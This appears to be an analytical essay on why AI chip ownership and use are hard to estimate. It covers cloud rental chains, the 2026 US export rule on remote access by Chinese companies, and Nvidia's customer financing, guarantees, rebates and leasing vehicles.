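One customer accounted for 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Epoch AI says this customer is almost certainly Microsoft, which sublets some of the capacity it rents from neoclouds to its own customers. OpenAI rents from both Microsoft and CoreWeave. The same GPU can therefore belong to CoreWeave, form part of Microsoft's cloud and run OpenAI's models. The supplier that sold the chips can also be the first to rent them.

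Chains like this can inflate estimates based on cloud revenue. Suppose Microsoft rents a GPU from CoreWeave for $2 an hour and OpenAI pays Microsoft $2.50 for it. The two cloud companies together report $4.50 of revenue for one hour of one GPU. An analyst who added up cloud revenue and divided by the $2 hourly price would count 2.25 GPUs instead of one.

A cloud company's accounts usually show only its direct customers, often without naming them. A chip supplier's accounts occasionally reveal a customer of those cloud companies. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 mentions an "AI research and deployment company" that contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself that way, and Epoch AI concludes that Nvidia very likely meant OpenAI. Nvidia's report does not give the amount or name the cloud companies.

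The compute a company owns and the compute it uses can diverge widely within a few months, as they did at SpaceX. SpaceX had about 1.75 million H100e at its two Colossus sites by the end of November 2026. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, and Google's contract covers about another 280,000 H100e, which left SpaceXAI at most about 1.2 million for its own models. Anthropic also rents an undisclosed part of Colossus 2, and the AI start-up Reflection rents a smaller amount from SpaceX. Google rents out its own chips to Anthropic while renting from SpaceX.

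### Contracts worth billions, spread over years

The announced value of a cloud contract is usually the most the customer will pay over several years if the cloud company delivers all the promised capacity. It is weak evidence of how many chips are running when the contract is announced.

For example, press reports in 2025 linked Meta to four large cloud contracts: $20 billion with Oracle, $10 billion with Google, and $14.2 billion and $3 billion with the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius, respectively. The Oracle deal was not officially confirmed. Spread over five or six years each, the contracts total $7 billion to $8 billion a year.

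Even that was far more than Meta was spending at the end of 2025. CoreWeave's chief executive said the company would bring Meta's capacity online in 2026. In the first quarter of that year, only two customers each provided more than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue, and Epoch AI identifies them as Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta therefore provided no more than 10%, which means it was paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of the contract's annual average. Epoch AI's central estimate for all of Meta's cloud spending at the end of 2025 is about $1.1 billion a year, with a 25% chance that it was zero.

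| Spending used in the calculation | Amount per year | H100e at $1.34 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All four contracts, treated as one year's spending | $47 billion | 4.0 million |
| The four contracts spread over their terms | $7.5 billion | 640,000 |
| Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 | $1.1 billion | 90,000 |

The first row is more than the 2.3 million H100e that Meta owned.

### Chinese companies renting abroad

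Governments, like analysts, struggle to find out who rents chips, and the US government cares most about Chinese tenants. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how Chinese companies came to rent advanced chips abroad that they could not buy. In October 2023 the United States barred exports of these chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not expressly cover chips that a foreign data centre would own and rent to a Chinese company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips. The article attributes much of this demand to data centres serving Chinese tenants, though smuggling into China probably accounts for some of it.

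US officials have named at least one tenant, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which they alleged was using Nvidia chips in data centres in East Asia, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. There is no good public estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's ownership data exclude rented compute, and its user estimates do not yet cover any Chinese developer.

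In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued a rule on cloud rentals. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

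Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* puts an H100 at about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of 750 from TechCrunch.

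For B200s, the limit is about 300 chips, or just over four racks. At $2 per H100e-hour, a Chinese company would pay about $13 million a year for this much compute. The chips would need only about 0.6 megawatts of IT power. An outsider has almost no chance of finding a rental that small in satellite images or in a large cloud company's accounts.

### What the US government can see

The November rule leaves most of the checking to exporters and data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control them. If a data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced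 AI Chips* (2026). The rule doesn't create a central register of tenants, so BIS will mostly learn about them from licence applications, companies' own disclosures and investigations.

Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule's start if they want to continue, so the first large set of applications could arrive by mid-February 2027. In guidance issued in May, BIS (2026) had told genuine data-centre operators that they could continue their existing activities if they otherwise complied with export rules. A smaller set of exporters already had to name some tenants under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026). It requires applicants for certain chip licences to list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, as well as users whose parent companies have their headquarters there.

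The November rule also covers chips already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for other customers and later starts renting to a Chinese company, the new use can require a licence. The rule also covers access through intermediaries, but a chain of rentals makes this hard to enforce. The exporter may know only the data centre, which may know only a cloud company that rents capacity to others. Data centres that serve Chinese companies only with recommender systems do not need a licence, although the exporter has to report the arrangement.

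Nvidia has its own, much looser limit. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia will not sell to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese customers. A cloud company with 10,000 B200s could meet Nvidia's condition while renting 4,000 of them to a Chinese developer, which is more than thirteen times the government's limit.

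BIS may not have the legal authority to enforce all of the rule. It previously advised that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology. It now claims that the 2023 restrictions already applied when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre. WilmerHale points out that BIS had pushed for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed one.

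That bill would explicitly empower BIS to regulate remote access to controlled chips. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, but not the Remote Access Security Act. IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version also defines cloud services too narrowly.

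Chinese companies can also rent chips inside the United States, and the November rule does little about that because it applies to hardware sent abroad. Two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act in June to address misuse of cloud services. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would let cloud companies report suspicious customers to the Commerce Department but not require them to.

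## Reading supplier loans, investments and guarantees

The records also show chip suppliers lending to their customers, investing in them and guaranteeing their obligations. A chip bought with this support counts like any other and normally belongs to the customer. But the support can mislead an analyst, because some of it lowers the price customers really pay, and some of it involves very large sums for sites that have no chips yet.

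Nvidia offers several kinds of support, and Nvidia (2026) reports each in a different part of its accounts for the quarter to July 2026.

| Support | Where the accounts show it | Amount | Who owns the chips | Effect on a chip count based on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to pay | Receivables | $63.1bn owed | The buyer | None |
| Equity stakes | Several lines of the balance sheet | About $99bn | The company Nvidia invested in, if it bought any | None, unless the investment hides a discount |
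| Lease guarantees | Note on commitments | Up to $108.5bn | The guarantee doesn't settle this | None |
| Capacity backstops | Note on commitments | $36bn | The cloud company | Slightly too high if Nvidia's share of rental income counts as chip sales |
| Rebates and similar programmes | Accrued liabilities | $7.4bn owed | The buyer | Too low if the analyst divides by list price |

Adding these amounts would not give a total for Nvidia's support. Customers already owe the $63.1 billion, whereas the guarantees are a ceiling on payments Nvidia may never make. Most of that ceiling comes from a deal Nvidia signed in August, after the quarter ended.

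### Longer payment terms

When Nvidia delivers chips before the buyer pays, it books the revenue and adds the unpaid invoice to its receivables. Analysts compare the two by calculating days of sales outstanding:

*receivables ÷ revenue for the quarter × days in the quarter*

For July 2026 this is 63.1 ÷ 96.2 × 91, or about 60 days. Three months earlier, customers owed $40.7 billion, or 45 days of sales. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) gives receivables of $81 billion for 25 October, or about 64 days of sales at that quarter's revenue of $115.8 billion.

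The investor Tunguz sees the jump from 45 to 60 days as a sign that Nvidia is financing customers with weaker balance sheets than the hyperscalers have. He writes that the number had stayed between 43 and 46 days for eight quarters, but Nvidia's own figures were higher. It reported 53 days for October 2025, down from 54 the quarter before, in results that Boardroom Alpha reproduces, and 51 days for January 2026 in its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. April's 45 days was therefore unusually low. Tunguz also compares 18% revenue growth over one quarter with a 64% rise in receivables over two. Over the single quarter, receivables rose 55%, still much faster than revenue.

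Nvidia's stated policy is that payment is generally due shortly after delivery, with longer terms of 90 days to a year for buyers with investment-grade credit ratings. Hyperscalers fit that description much better than most neoclouds do, so the rise in receivables doesn't by itself show that Nvidia is lending to customers who can't pay.

Nearly everything Nvidia sells on terms of 90 days or more is still unpaid when the quarter ends, while at 45 days about half of a quarter's sales are unpaid. If 45 days is normal and longer terms caused the whole rise to the July figure, Nvidia must have given terms that long on about $31 billion of the July quarter's sales, or nearly a third. If January's 51 days is normal, the amount falls to about $21 billion.

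Deliveries late in the quarter could have the same effect without any change in payment terms. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems generated nearly $20 billion in revenue in the October quarter, their first in production, according to Tom's Hardware. If most of them shipped in the last few weeks of the quarter, buyers on ordinary terms would not yet have had to pay when it ended.

The share of Nvidia's receivables owed by its three largest customers fell between January and July. Those customers owed about $31 billion in July, up 44% since January, while total receivables rose by 64%. Realtid's *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk* (2026) reports that Nvidia's concentrated receivables doubled over the same six months, from $21.5 billion to $44.1 billion. These two figures are not directly comparable, because Nvidia discloses the share of each customer that owes a large part of the total, and the first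 figure covers three such customers while the second covers five.

Credit doesn't change how many chips Nvidia has delivered or who bought them. But it can distort the comparison between estimated purchases and capital expenditure if a company's capex figure counts only cash payments. A hyperscaler with a year to pay could install $10 billion of GPUs in 2026 and report the spending in 2027. Its estimated purchases for 2026 would then look too large for its capex, even though both figures were correct. Companies may disclose the unpaid part elsewhere, as Nvidia does for $1.2 billion of property, equipment and intangible assets that it had acquired but not paid for in the first half of its fiscal year.

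### Equity stakes

Nvidia's stakes in other companies were worth about $99 billion at the end of July 2026, up from $40 billion in January. The July total includes $42.8 billion of listed shares and similar securities, another $5.0 billion that Nvidia could not sell for some time, and $51.2 billion of holdings not publicly traded.

According to Nvidia's cash-flow statement, the increase came from $42.4 billion of equity purchases and $23.7 billion of gains on its holdings, less $7.2 billion of sales, over six months. Only the purchases could have given customers money to spend on chips. If all of that money had gone to chip buyers and they had immediately spent it on Nvidia orders, it would have paid for about a quarter of Nvidia's $164.3 billion of data-centre revenue in the same period.

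The real fraction must be lower, because Nvidia has invested not only in chip buyers such as OpenAI, xAI, CoreWeave and Nebius but also in the chipmaker Intel, and even an AI developer has to pay for salaries and electricity. But a small investment can support a much larger purchase. A neocloud that raises $1 billion from Nvidia and borrows $3 billion can buy $4 billion of equipment, and the lenders might not have provided the $3 billion without Nvidia's investment.

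By July, Nvidia had promised to invest another $25 billion in AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies, subject to certain conditions, with $18 billion scheduled by the end of January 2027. Perera points out that these payments can fall due even if every customer pays its bills on time.

Buying shares in a company does not give Nvidia title to that company's chips. If Nvidia controlled the companies it invests in, it would generally have to include their equipment in its own accounts, but all of its property and equipment came to just $14.3 billion in July. The stakes also have little effect on a count of chips sold, because Nvidia reports gains on shares separately from revenue. Those gains made up $7.8 billion of its $71.5 billion pre-tax income in the July quarter.

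The exception is an investment that works as a discount. Suppose Nvidia pays $500 million for shares worth $400 million, and the company orders $1 billion of chips in return. The chips effectively cost the company $900 million. Accounting rules should require Nvidia to deduct the extra $100 million from revenue, but an outsider has little chance of checking what a private company's shares were worth.

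### Lease guarantees and the Ohio campus

Nvidia's older guarantees cover rent that AI cloud companies owe on data centres. In July 2026, Nvidia could have owed at most $3.5 billion under these guarantees, and the cloud companies had put $712 million in escrow to reduce the risk. Nvidia's exposure falls as the companies pay their rent over five to seven years.

The guarantee of OpenAI's rent and power payments in Ohio, capped at $105 billion, is thirty times as large. It covers nine buildings that SB Energy is developing and that an OpenAI affiliate will lease for 20 years each. Each part of the guarantee generally takes effect when its building is complete and the lease begins. Nvidia expects the first parts to take effect in the fiscal year that starts on 31 January 2028.

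Perera examined the signed guarantee for the first building, which SB Energy filed with the US securities regulator on 19 November. Nvidia makes its main payment only if the tenant commits a qualifying default and fails to fix it within the time the lease allows. Nvidia can then check the landlord's claim and choose a remedy. The guarantee can end early, for example if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

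The exposure grows as buildings open and shrinks as OpenAI pays, according to an Nvidia statement quoted by ABC Color. Each building accounts for an average of $11.7 billion of the cap. If one building's guarantee started at that amount and fell evenly to zero over 20 years, about $8.8 billion would remain after five years.

The $105 billion is a guarantee, not a loan, and Nvidia handed over no cash under it. Separately, Nvidia paid SB Energy $1.5 billion in August in advance for shares in the company.

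The cap isn't a chip sale either, and the guarantee doesn't show whether anyone has ordered chips for the buildings or who will own them. An analyst who mistook the cap for orders at $43,000 per chip would add about 2.4 million B300s to the count. That total might look reasonable, because the buildings' 4.25 gigawatts of IT power could run about 1.9 million B300s at the power per chip assumed for CoreWeave.

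Perera found that the landlord can also sell one of the buildings with its lease but without the protection, keeping the right to any later payments from Nvidia, if the buyer waives that right in writing. If OpenAI then defaulted, the new owner and its bank would have a building without a paying tenant, and Nvidia would owe the money to the previous owner. No such sale appears in the filings.

Nvidia's guarantees outside Ohio rose from $3.5 billion in July to about $13 billion in October, judging by its total of $118 billion. By then, Nvidia described its arrangements as including hardware as well as land, power and buildings. Guarantees on hardware matter more for ownership estimates because they may help finance the chips themselves, sometimes through leasing vehicles that need a promise about the chips' resale value.

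Nvidia has also signed data-centre leases that it intends to pass on to other companies. They account for $20 billion of future payments and are due to start in fiscal 2028 and 2029. Until Nvidia reassigns them, lease records would list Nvidia as the tenant of sites it doesn't plan to use.

### Capacity backstops

A neocloud that wants to borrow money for chips has to convince lenders that it will find customers. Nvidia can help by promising to pay for a minimum amount of the capacity. In return, Nvidia takes a share of the rental revenue above that minimum, as its finance chief, Colette Kress, explained in remarks reported by Fortune (2026).

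Suppose a neocloud buys 10,000 GPUs and can rent them out for $3 an hour each, or $263 million a year if they are always rented. Nvidia promises to pay for 60% of the capacity at the same price, which guarantees the neocloud $158 million a year.

| Capacity rented by other customers | Their payments | Nvidia pays | Revenue in which Nvidia has a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $79m | $79m | None |
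| 60% | $158m | Nothing | None |
| 80% | $210m | Nothing | $53m |

The neocloud owns the GPUs in every row. In the first row, Nvidia pays the neocloud for 3,000 of them and could use them for its own research or leave them idle. An analyst who estimated how many chips are in use from the neocloud's revenue would count those 3,000 even if they were idle.

CoreWeave disclosed an agreement of this kind in September 2025. Until April 2032, Nvidia has to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others, under an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Spread evenly over the term, that is a little under $1 billion a year, enough to rent about 55,000 H100e at $2 an hour each. CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100e installed at the end of 2025, so the order protects it against a moderate fall in demand but could not replace its main customers.

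In July 2026, Nvidia's commitments under its AI cloud agreements totalled $36 billion. None was due before fiscal 2028, which begins in February 2027, and the most due in any single year was $8 billion, in fiscal 2029. By October the total had fallen to $32 billion.

That fall may be good news for the neoclouds, depending on its cause. Nvidia's commitment shrinks when outside customers use the capacity, but also when Nvidia uses it for its own research. Only outside use would show that demand exists without Nvidia, and the $32 billion figure alone doesn't show how much of the fall came from each.

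These agreements could also add a small error to future chip counts. Kress said that Nvidia gets "paid twice", once for the hardware and again through its share of the rent. If Nvidia includes the second payment in its data-centre revenue, an analyst has to subtract it before dividing that revenue by the price of a chip. Each $1 billion left in would overstate the count by about 23,000 B300s.

### Rebates and warrants

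Rebates are the form of support most likely to distort a count of chips sold. Suppose Nvidia sells 100,000 chips at a list price of $30,000 and gives the buyer 10% back. It invoices $3.0 billion but reports revenue of $2.7 billion after deducting the rebate. Dividing that revenue by the list price gives 90,000 chips, which is 10,000 too few. The analyst needs the net price:

*chips = revenue ÷ (list price × (1 − rebate rate))*

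With a 10% rebate, dividing $2.7 billion by $27,000 gives the correct count of 100,000 chips. But the rebate should be deducted only once. If the analyst's price already comes from what customers paid after rebates, taking off another 10% would raise the estimate to about 111,000.

Nvidia's accounts don't give the rebate rate. At the end of July, Nvidia owed customers $7.4 billion under what it calls customer programs, up from $5.3 billion in January. The July balance equals about 4% of the half-year's revenue, but it doesn't measure the rebates granted in that period, because it excludes any that Nvidia granted and paid within the six months and can include older ones. It also covers Nvidia's whole business, including gaming.

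A supplier can also give a discount in shares. In October 2025 AMD granted OpenAI warrants, which give it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it deploys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and as AMD's share price reaches a series of targets, the highest being $600.

US accounting rules generally require a supplier to deduct such warrants from revenue as it sells the chips, at their value on the day it granted them. Suppose AMD charges $20 billion for a gigawatt of equipment and values all the warrants at $16 billion, or $2.7 billion per gigawatt (both totals are invented). AMD would then report $17.3 billion of revenue per gigawatt, and an analyst who divided that by the invoice price per chip would undercount the chips by about 13%.

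OpenAI's gain from the warrants could differ greatly from the amount AMD deducts. If OpenAI earned every warrant and AMD's share price were $600, OpenAI's shares would be worth $96 billion, six times the value assumed in the example, but AMD's revenue per chip would stay the same. A price calculated from AMD's accounts is therefore suitable for counting chips but a poor guide to their final cost to OpenAI.

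Warrants can also go from a customer or partner to the supplier. In the July quarter Nvidia received warrants, worth $824 million at the end of the period, to buy shares in listed companies. In the note that reports this, Nvidia doesn't name the companies or say what it gave them in return. If any of the warrants partly paid for chips, the buyer's cash spending would understate what it bought.

### The dispute over circular financing

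Critics argue that Nvidia is funding some of the demand for its own chips. One of them, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, calls its deals circular. According to Realtid, he has also disclosed bets against Nvidia's shares. Nvidia responded in a seven-page memo, rejecting comparisons with past accounting frauds and saying that its customers paid within 53 days. The payment argument is weaker now that customers take about 64 days, though that is still a short time to pay for a data centre's worth of chips.

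The usual historical comparison is with Lucent, an American maker of telephone and network equipment that lent money to its customers during the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend one customer, Winstar, up to $2 billion to build its network. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001. A US appeals court later upheld findings that Lucent had pushed Winstar into buying equipment well before it needed to, which helped Lucent report more revenue. Winstar did buy real equipment, but the sales were a bad guide to how much network capacity its customers wanted.

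Nvidia says its position is different because it isn't the lender. "Independent capital still underwrites every deal on its own merits," Kress said in August. This difference matters because a bank that stands to lose its own money has a reason to examine the neocloud's customers and costs, whereas Lucent had a reason to overlook Winstar's weaknesses to sell more equipment.

But the banks assess these deals with Nvidia's support included. According to Fortune, Nvidia's promise of minimum payments is what satisfies them. Their approval is therefore weaker evidence that the neocloud could have borrowed without that promise. If the promise covers most of the loan payments, the bank may be judging Nvidia's credit more than the neocloud's.

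The Financial Times's Lex column calls the arrangements "back-to-back" rather than circular. That term may better describe a deal in which an outside customer's contract supports the loan, as Meta's contract does for CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan. It fits less well when Nvidia is the customer of last resort.

Much of this dispute comes from treating several different claims as one. The most extreme claim is that the chips don't exist, and supplier financing is not evidence for it. Nvidia's sales are consistent with the supply of memory and packaging, and many of the chips are in data centres that researchers can see from above. Delivered chips can still sit idle, as some of Winstar's equipment did, so revenue is better evidence that chips were delivered than that they are in use.

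It is much more plausible that some sales would not have happened without Nvidia's help. According to Realtid, Nvidia says in its risk disclosures that AI clouds and model makers have real demand but can't obtain investment-grade financing. Customers outside Nvidia's hyperscale category, including the neoclouds, provided about 44% of its data-centre revenue in the October quarter. If a third of those purchases depended on Nvidia's support, ending that support would cut data-centre revenue by about 15%.

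That third is only an illustration, and the right number is hard to find. Some of these customers are ordinary businesses that pay without help, while some hyperscaler purchases depend on renting chips to AI developers that Nvidia has funded. The number matters for forecasting future sales but not for counting past ones, because the chips Nvidia has already delivered would still exist if the support ended.

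Nvidia's support for its customers gives it influence over what they buy, as its near-exclusive right to equip the Ohio campus shows. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum, told Asianet Newsable that neoclouds are Nvidia's "biggest sustained bet" on building large cloud companies that won't turn to custom chips. But this influence doesn't give Nvidia control over its customers' compute, because it doesn't let Nvidia choose which models run on the chips. An ownership estimate should count the chips as the customer's, but a competition regulator has good reason to record Nvidia's influence separately.

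### The Federal Reserve's account

The US Federal Reserve examined these arrangements in its Financial Stability Report of 13 November 2026. According to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026), the circular financing described in the report includes investments by both cloud companies and GPU makers, and purchases of both computing capacity and chips.

According to Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, the Fed said the largest companies might absorb losses in a downturn and so protect the rest of the financial system, but their own exposure could then be "substantially larger" than the liabilities on their balance sheets. The Fed also compared the investment boom to the telecoms boom of the late 1990s and said the current one might soon be larger.

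Large technology companies' off-balance-sheet obligations are already much larger than the debt on their balance sheets. In the second quarter of 2026, seven of these companies had more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments and nearly $1 trillion of leases that had not started, compared with less than $1 trillion of debt. The off-balance-sheet totals include energy contracts and promises about the resale value of chips as well as data-centre rent, so nobody can convert them into a number of chips.

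Adding up such obligations across companies can also count the same payment more than once. In Ohio, for example, OpenAI owes the rent and Nvidia guarantees part of it, but the landlord can collect each dollar only once. A guarantee shows who might have to pay, but it doesn't add to the money available for buying chips.

The Fed's borrowing figures are closer to the money companies have raised. By October 2026, companies had issued $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, about five times the $130 billion they issued in all of 2023. Habertürk's *Fed'in raporu yapay zekanın finansal istikrara yönelik riskler arasında öne çıktığını gösterdi* (2026) reports that the Fed estimated the public debt outstanding at more than $1.1 trillion but said that large amounts of private credit made the full total hard to measure. Private credit is lending by investment funds and others outside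 the public bond market, and borrowers often publish little about it. An analyst who relies on public filings will therefore miss some of the lenders that have a claim on AI chips.

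## Chips owned by financing vehicles or rented back by the supplier

Investors can finance AI chips through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that exists to own particular assets and borrow against them. An SPV can own 200,000 GPUs without having any engineers or a data centre. When Nvidia sells chips to a cloud company and then rents capacity from it, Nvidia becomes a user of chips it no longer owns.

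### How a vehicle buys and leases chips

Suppose an AI company wants 200,000 GPUs at $50,000 each, including networking, but doesn't want to raise $10 billion itself. The price is realistic, since Epoch AI puts Nvidia's GB200 racks at just under $50,000 per GPU, but the other terms are invented.

1. Investors put $3 billion of equity into a new vehicle, and lenders provide $7 billion at 9% interest.
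2. The vehicle orders the GPUs, or takes over an order that the AI company has already placed.
3. The AI company leases the GPUs for five years at $2.4 billion a year and runs them in a data centre.
4. Each year the vehicle pays the lenders $1.8 billion in interest and principal. The investors get the other $0.6 billion.
5. After five years the vehicle has repaid the debt. The AI company returns the GPUs, renews the lease or buys them.

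By then the investors have only recovered the $3 billion they put in. Their entire profit depends on what five-year-old GPUs are worth, so they have good reason to want a promise about resale value.

| Position | Company in the example |
|---|---|
| Owner | The vehicle |
| Buyer of record | The vehicle, or a server maker that supplies it |
| Operator | The AI company, or a cloud company it hires |
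| User | The AI company |
| Company that takes the GPUs if the rent stops | The vehicle, or its lenders if it then defaults on the loan |

The rent comes to $1.37 per GPU-hour, well under half the $3.30 that SemiAnalysis found for GB200s in the cloud, because the AI company pays for power, space and staff separately. An analyst who divided the total rent by the cloud price would infer 83,000 GPUs instead of 200,000.

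US commercial law treats a contract as a secured loan, even if it is called a lease, when the AI company cannot cancel it and can buy the GPUs at the end for a nominal price. The AI company then counts as the owner of the chips and the financing vehicle as its lender.

### Whose accounts show the chips

The financing vehicle legally owns the chips, but its balance sheet may not list them. Under US accounting rules, if a lease covers most of an asset's useful life, the lessor removes the asset from its books and records the rent it expects to receive. Companies usually write off AI servers over five or six years, so a five-year lease would probably meet this condition.

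Once the lease begins, the AI company records a right to use the GPUs and a liability for the rent. It may show these separately from equipment it bought, and its capital expenditure may leave them out. This weakens the capex check on chip purchases, because a company that leased $10 billion of GPUs could report far too little spending to account for them.

Another company may also have to *consolidate* the vehicle, which means including all its assets and debts in its own accounts. With an ordinary company, the majority shareholder normally does this. A different test applies to a vehicle with too little equity to finance itself, or with shareholders who have no real control. A company must consolidate such a vehicle if it has both:

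- the power to direct the activities that most affect the vehicle's finances, and
- a share of its losses or gains that could be significant to the vehicle.

Accountants call this company the primary beneficiary. For a vehicle that leases out chips, the most important activity may be finding a new renter or buyer when the lease ends. If an outside manager controls that activity, the AI company can use every chip and still keep the vehicle out of its accounts. If the AI company controls it and has also promised to cover a fall in the chips' value, it will probably have to consolidate the vehicle.

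A supplier that invests in a vehicle has to apply the same primary-beneficiary test. In July 2026 Nvidia had $3.3 billion invested in infrastructure financiers under an accounting method for stakes that give influence but not control. Some of these financiers are subject to the test, and Nvidia could lose at most $4.7 billion on those, including money it had promised but not yet paid. It concluded that it was not the primary beneficiary of any of them, so it reports its stakes but not the financiers' assets. The stakes are a poor guide to how many chips the financiers own, because the financiers can buy most of their chips with borrowed money.

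### When a sale is really a lease or a loan

If a supplier has a duty or a right to buy its chips back, US revenue rules treat it as still controlling them, so it cannot report a sale even after delivering the chips and collecting the full price. How it accounts for the deal instead depends on the buyback price, adjusted for interest.

| Supplier's promise on $10 billion of chips | Accounting treatment | Supplier's revenue |
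|---|---|---|
| It must or may buy them back for $3 billion after four years | Lease | About $7 billion, spread over four years |
| It must or may buy them back for $11 billion after one year | Loan to the supplier | None; the extra $1 billion is interest |
| It will cover part of any fall in their resale value, but not take them back | Normally a sale | Somewhat under $10 billion, mostly on delivery |

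If the *buyer* can return the chips for an agreed price, the treatment depends on whether the buyer is likely to do so. An agreed price far above the expected market value gives the buyer a strong reason to return the chips, so the deal counts as a lease or a loan. Otherwise, it counts as a sale with a right of return.

These rules can make a chip count based on revenue far too low. In the lease case, the supplier reports about $1.75 billion in the first year. Dividing that by $50,000 per GPU gives 35,000 GPUs instead of 200,000. In the loan case, the count misses all the GPUs, although they may be running at a customer's site.

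Nvidia probably has few deals of either kind. Chips in such deals would stay on its balance sheet, but in July its property, equipment and finished goods totalled only about $21 billion, compared with $164.3 billion of data-centre revenue in the previous six months.

### Outside investors in Colossus 2

xAI and outside investors jointly own Colossus 2, but Epoch AI assigns the whole site to xAI for simplicity. By the end of November 2026 this choice affected about 1.48 million of the 1.75 million H100e at the two Colossus sites. If the investors owned half of Colossus 2, xAI's own holdings would fall to about 1 million H100e. (The half is only an illustration, since Epoch AI gives no figure for the investors' share.)

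"Jointly own" could describe two arrangements. The investors might own some of the chips through a vehicle that leases them to xAI, in which case an analyst could list those chips under the vehicle. Or they might own shares in a company that owns the whole site, including every chip, in which case the ownership table would need to show who controls that company.

Assigning the site to xAI does little harm to a forecast of AI development, because xAI runs the site and decides who gets the capacity. A lender or financial regulator needs to know who legally owns which chips, because xAI cannot freely sell or pledge chips that belong to someone else. Reassigning the investors' part would only move it from xAI to "Other", so the world total would stay the same.

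Outside investors in a data centre may not own any of its chips. Epoch AI reports that Crusoe, a data-centre developer, and Blue Owl, an investment firm, own or co-own the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Oracle reportedly buys all the computing equipment. OpenAI is the main user but has no stake in the site, as far as Epoch AI knows. Assigning Abilene's GPUs to the site's owners would therefore wrongly credit Oracle's chips to Crusoe and Blue Owl.

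### Anthropic's TPUs

Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs for itself through Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026. In April, Epoch AI expected Anthropic to own 10% to 20% of the year's TPU output.

Epoch AI based that estimate on power rather than the value of the order. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had spoken of 1 gigawatt of TPU compute for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI assumed about 1,700 watts per chip, including other IT equipment, which gives roughly 600,000 chips. Some analysts forecast output of more than 4 million TPUs for the year, so Anthropic's share would be about 15%.

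The forecast of 4 million TPUs now looks high. Broadcom shipped just under half a million in the second quarter and about 800,000 in the third. If the first quarter matched the second and the fourth reaches a million, the year's total will be about 2.8 million. Anthropic's 600,000 would then be 22% of the total, provided Broadcom delivers the full gigawatt and these totals include Anthropic's chips.

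The $21 billion is much harder to convert into a number of chips. Spread over 600,000 chips, it comes to $35,000 each, nearly three times the $12,000 that Epoch AI estimates Google pays. The order may include complete racks and networking, or it may cover more than the first gigawatt. At $12,000 each, $21 billion would buy 1.75 million TPUs, which would need about 3 gigawatts.

Even 600,000 TPUv7s amount to about 1.4 million H100e, more than all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. But Anthropic may not own them. Reports in 2026 described leasing vehicles backed by Broadcom for Anthropic's TPUs. If a vehicle buys the chips, it owns them and Anthropic uses them, even if Broadcom first described the order as Anthropic's. Backing a vehicle would not normally make Broadcom the owner either, unless Broadcom controlled the vehicle or had agreed to buy the chips back.

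The order also appears linked to a data centre that the cloud company Fluidstack is developing with Anthropic. Epoch AI calls that project's ownership "complicated". Until the contracts are public, the safest correction is to subtract any TPUs sold this way from Google's total and list them separately, with Anthropic as the user and the owner marked as uncertain.

### Nvidia's financing platforms

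In August 2026 Nvidia announced plans for "independent compute financing platforms" with six investment firms: Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The aim was to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors over time. At $50,000 per GPU, that would buy 10 million Blackwell GPUs, or about 25 million H100e, which is more than the world's stock at the end of 2025.

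None of this was firm enough to include in a chip count. Nvidia had signed only memorandums of understanding and warned in its quarterly report that they might not lead to final agreements. The plan also covers AI infrastructure in general, so some of the money could go to buildings and power.

| Part of the plan | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| More than $500 billion of outside capital | A target, subject to final agreements |
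| Funding for a particular project | For the investment firms to assess and provide |
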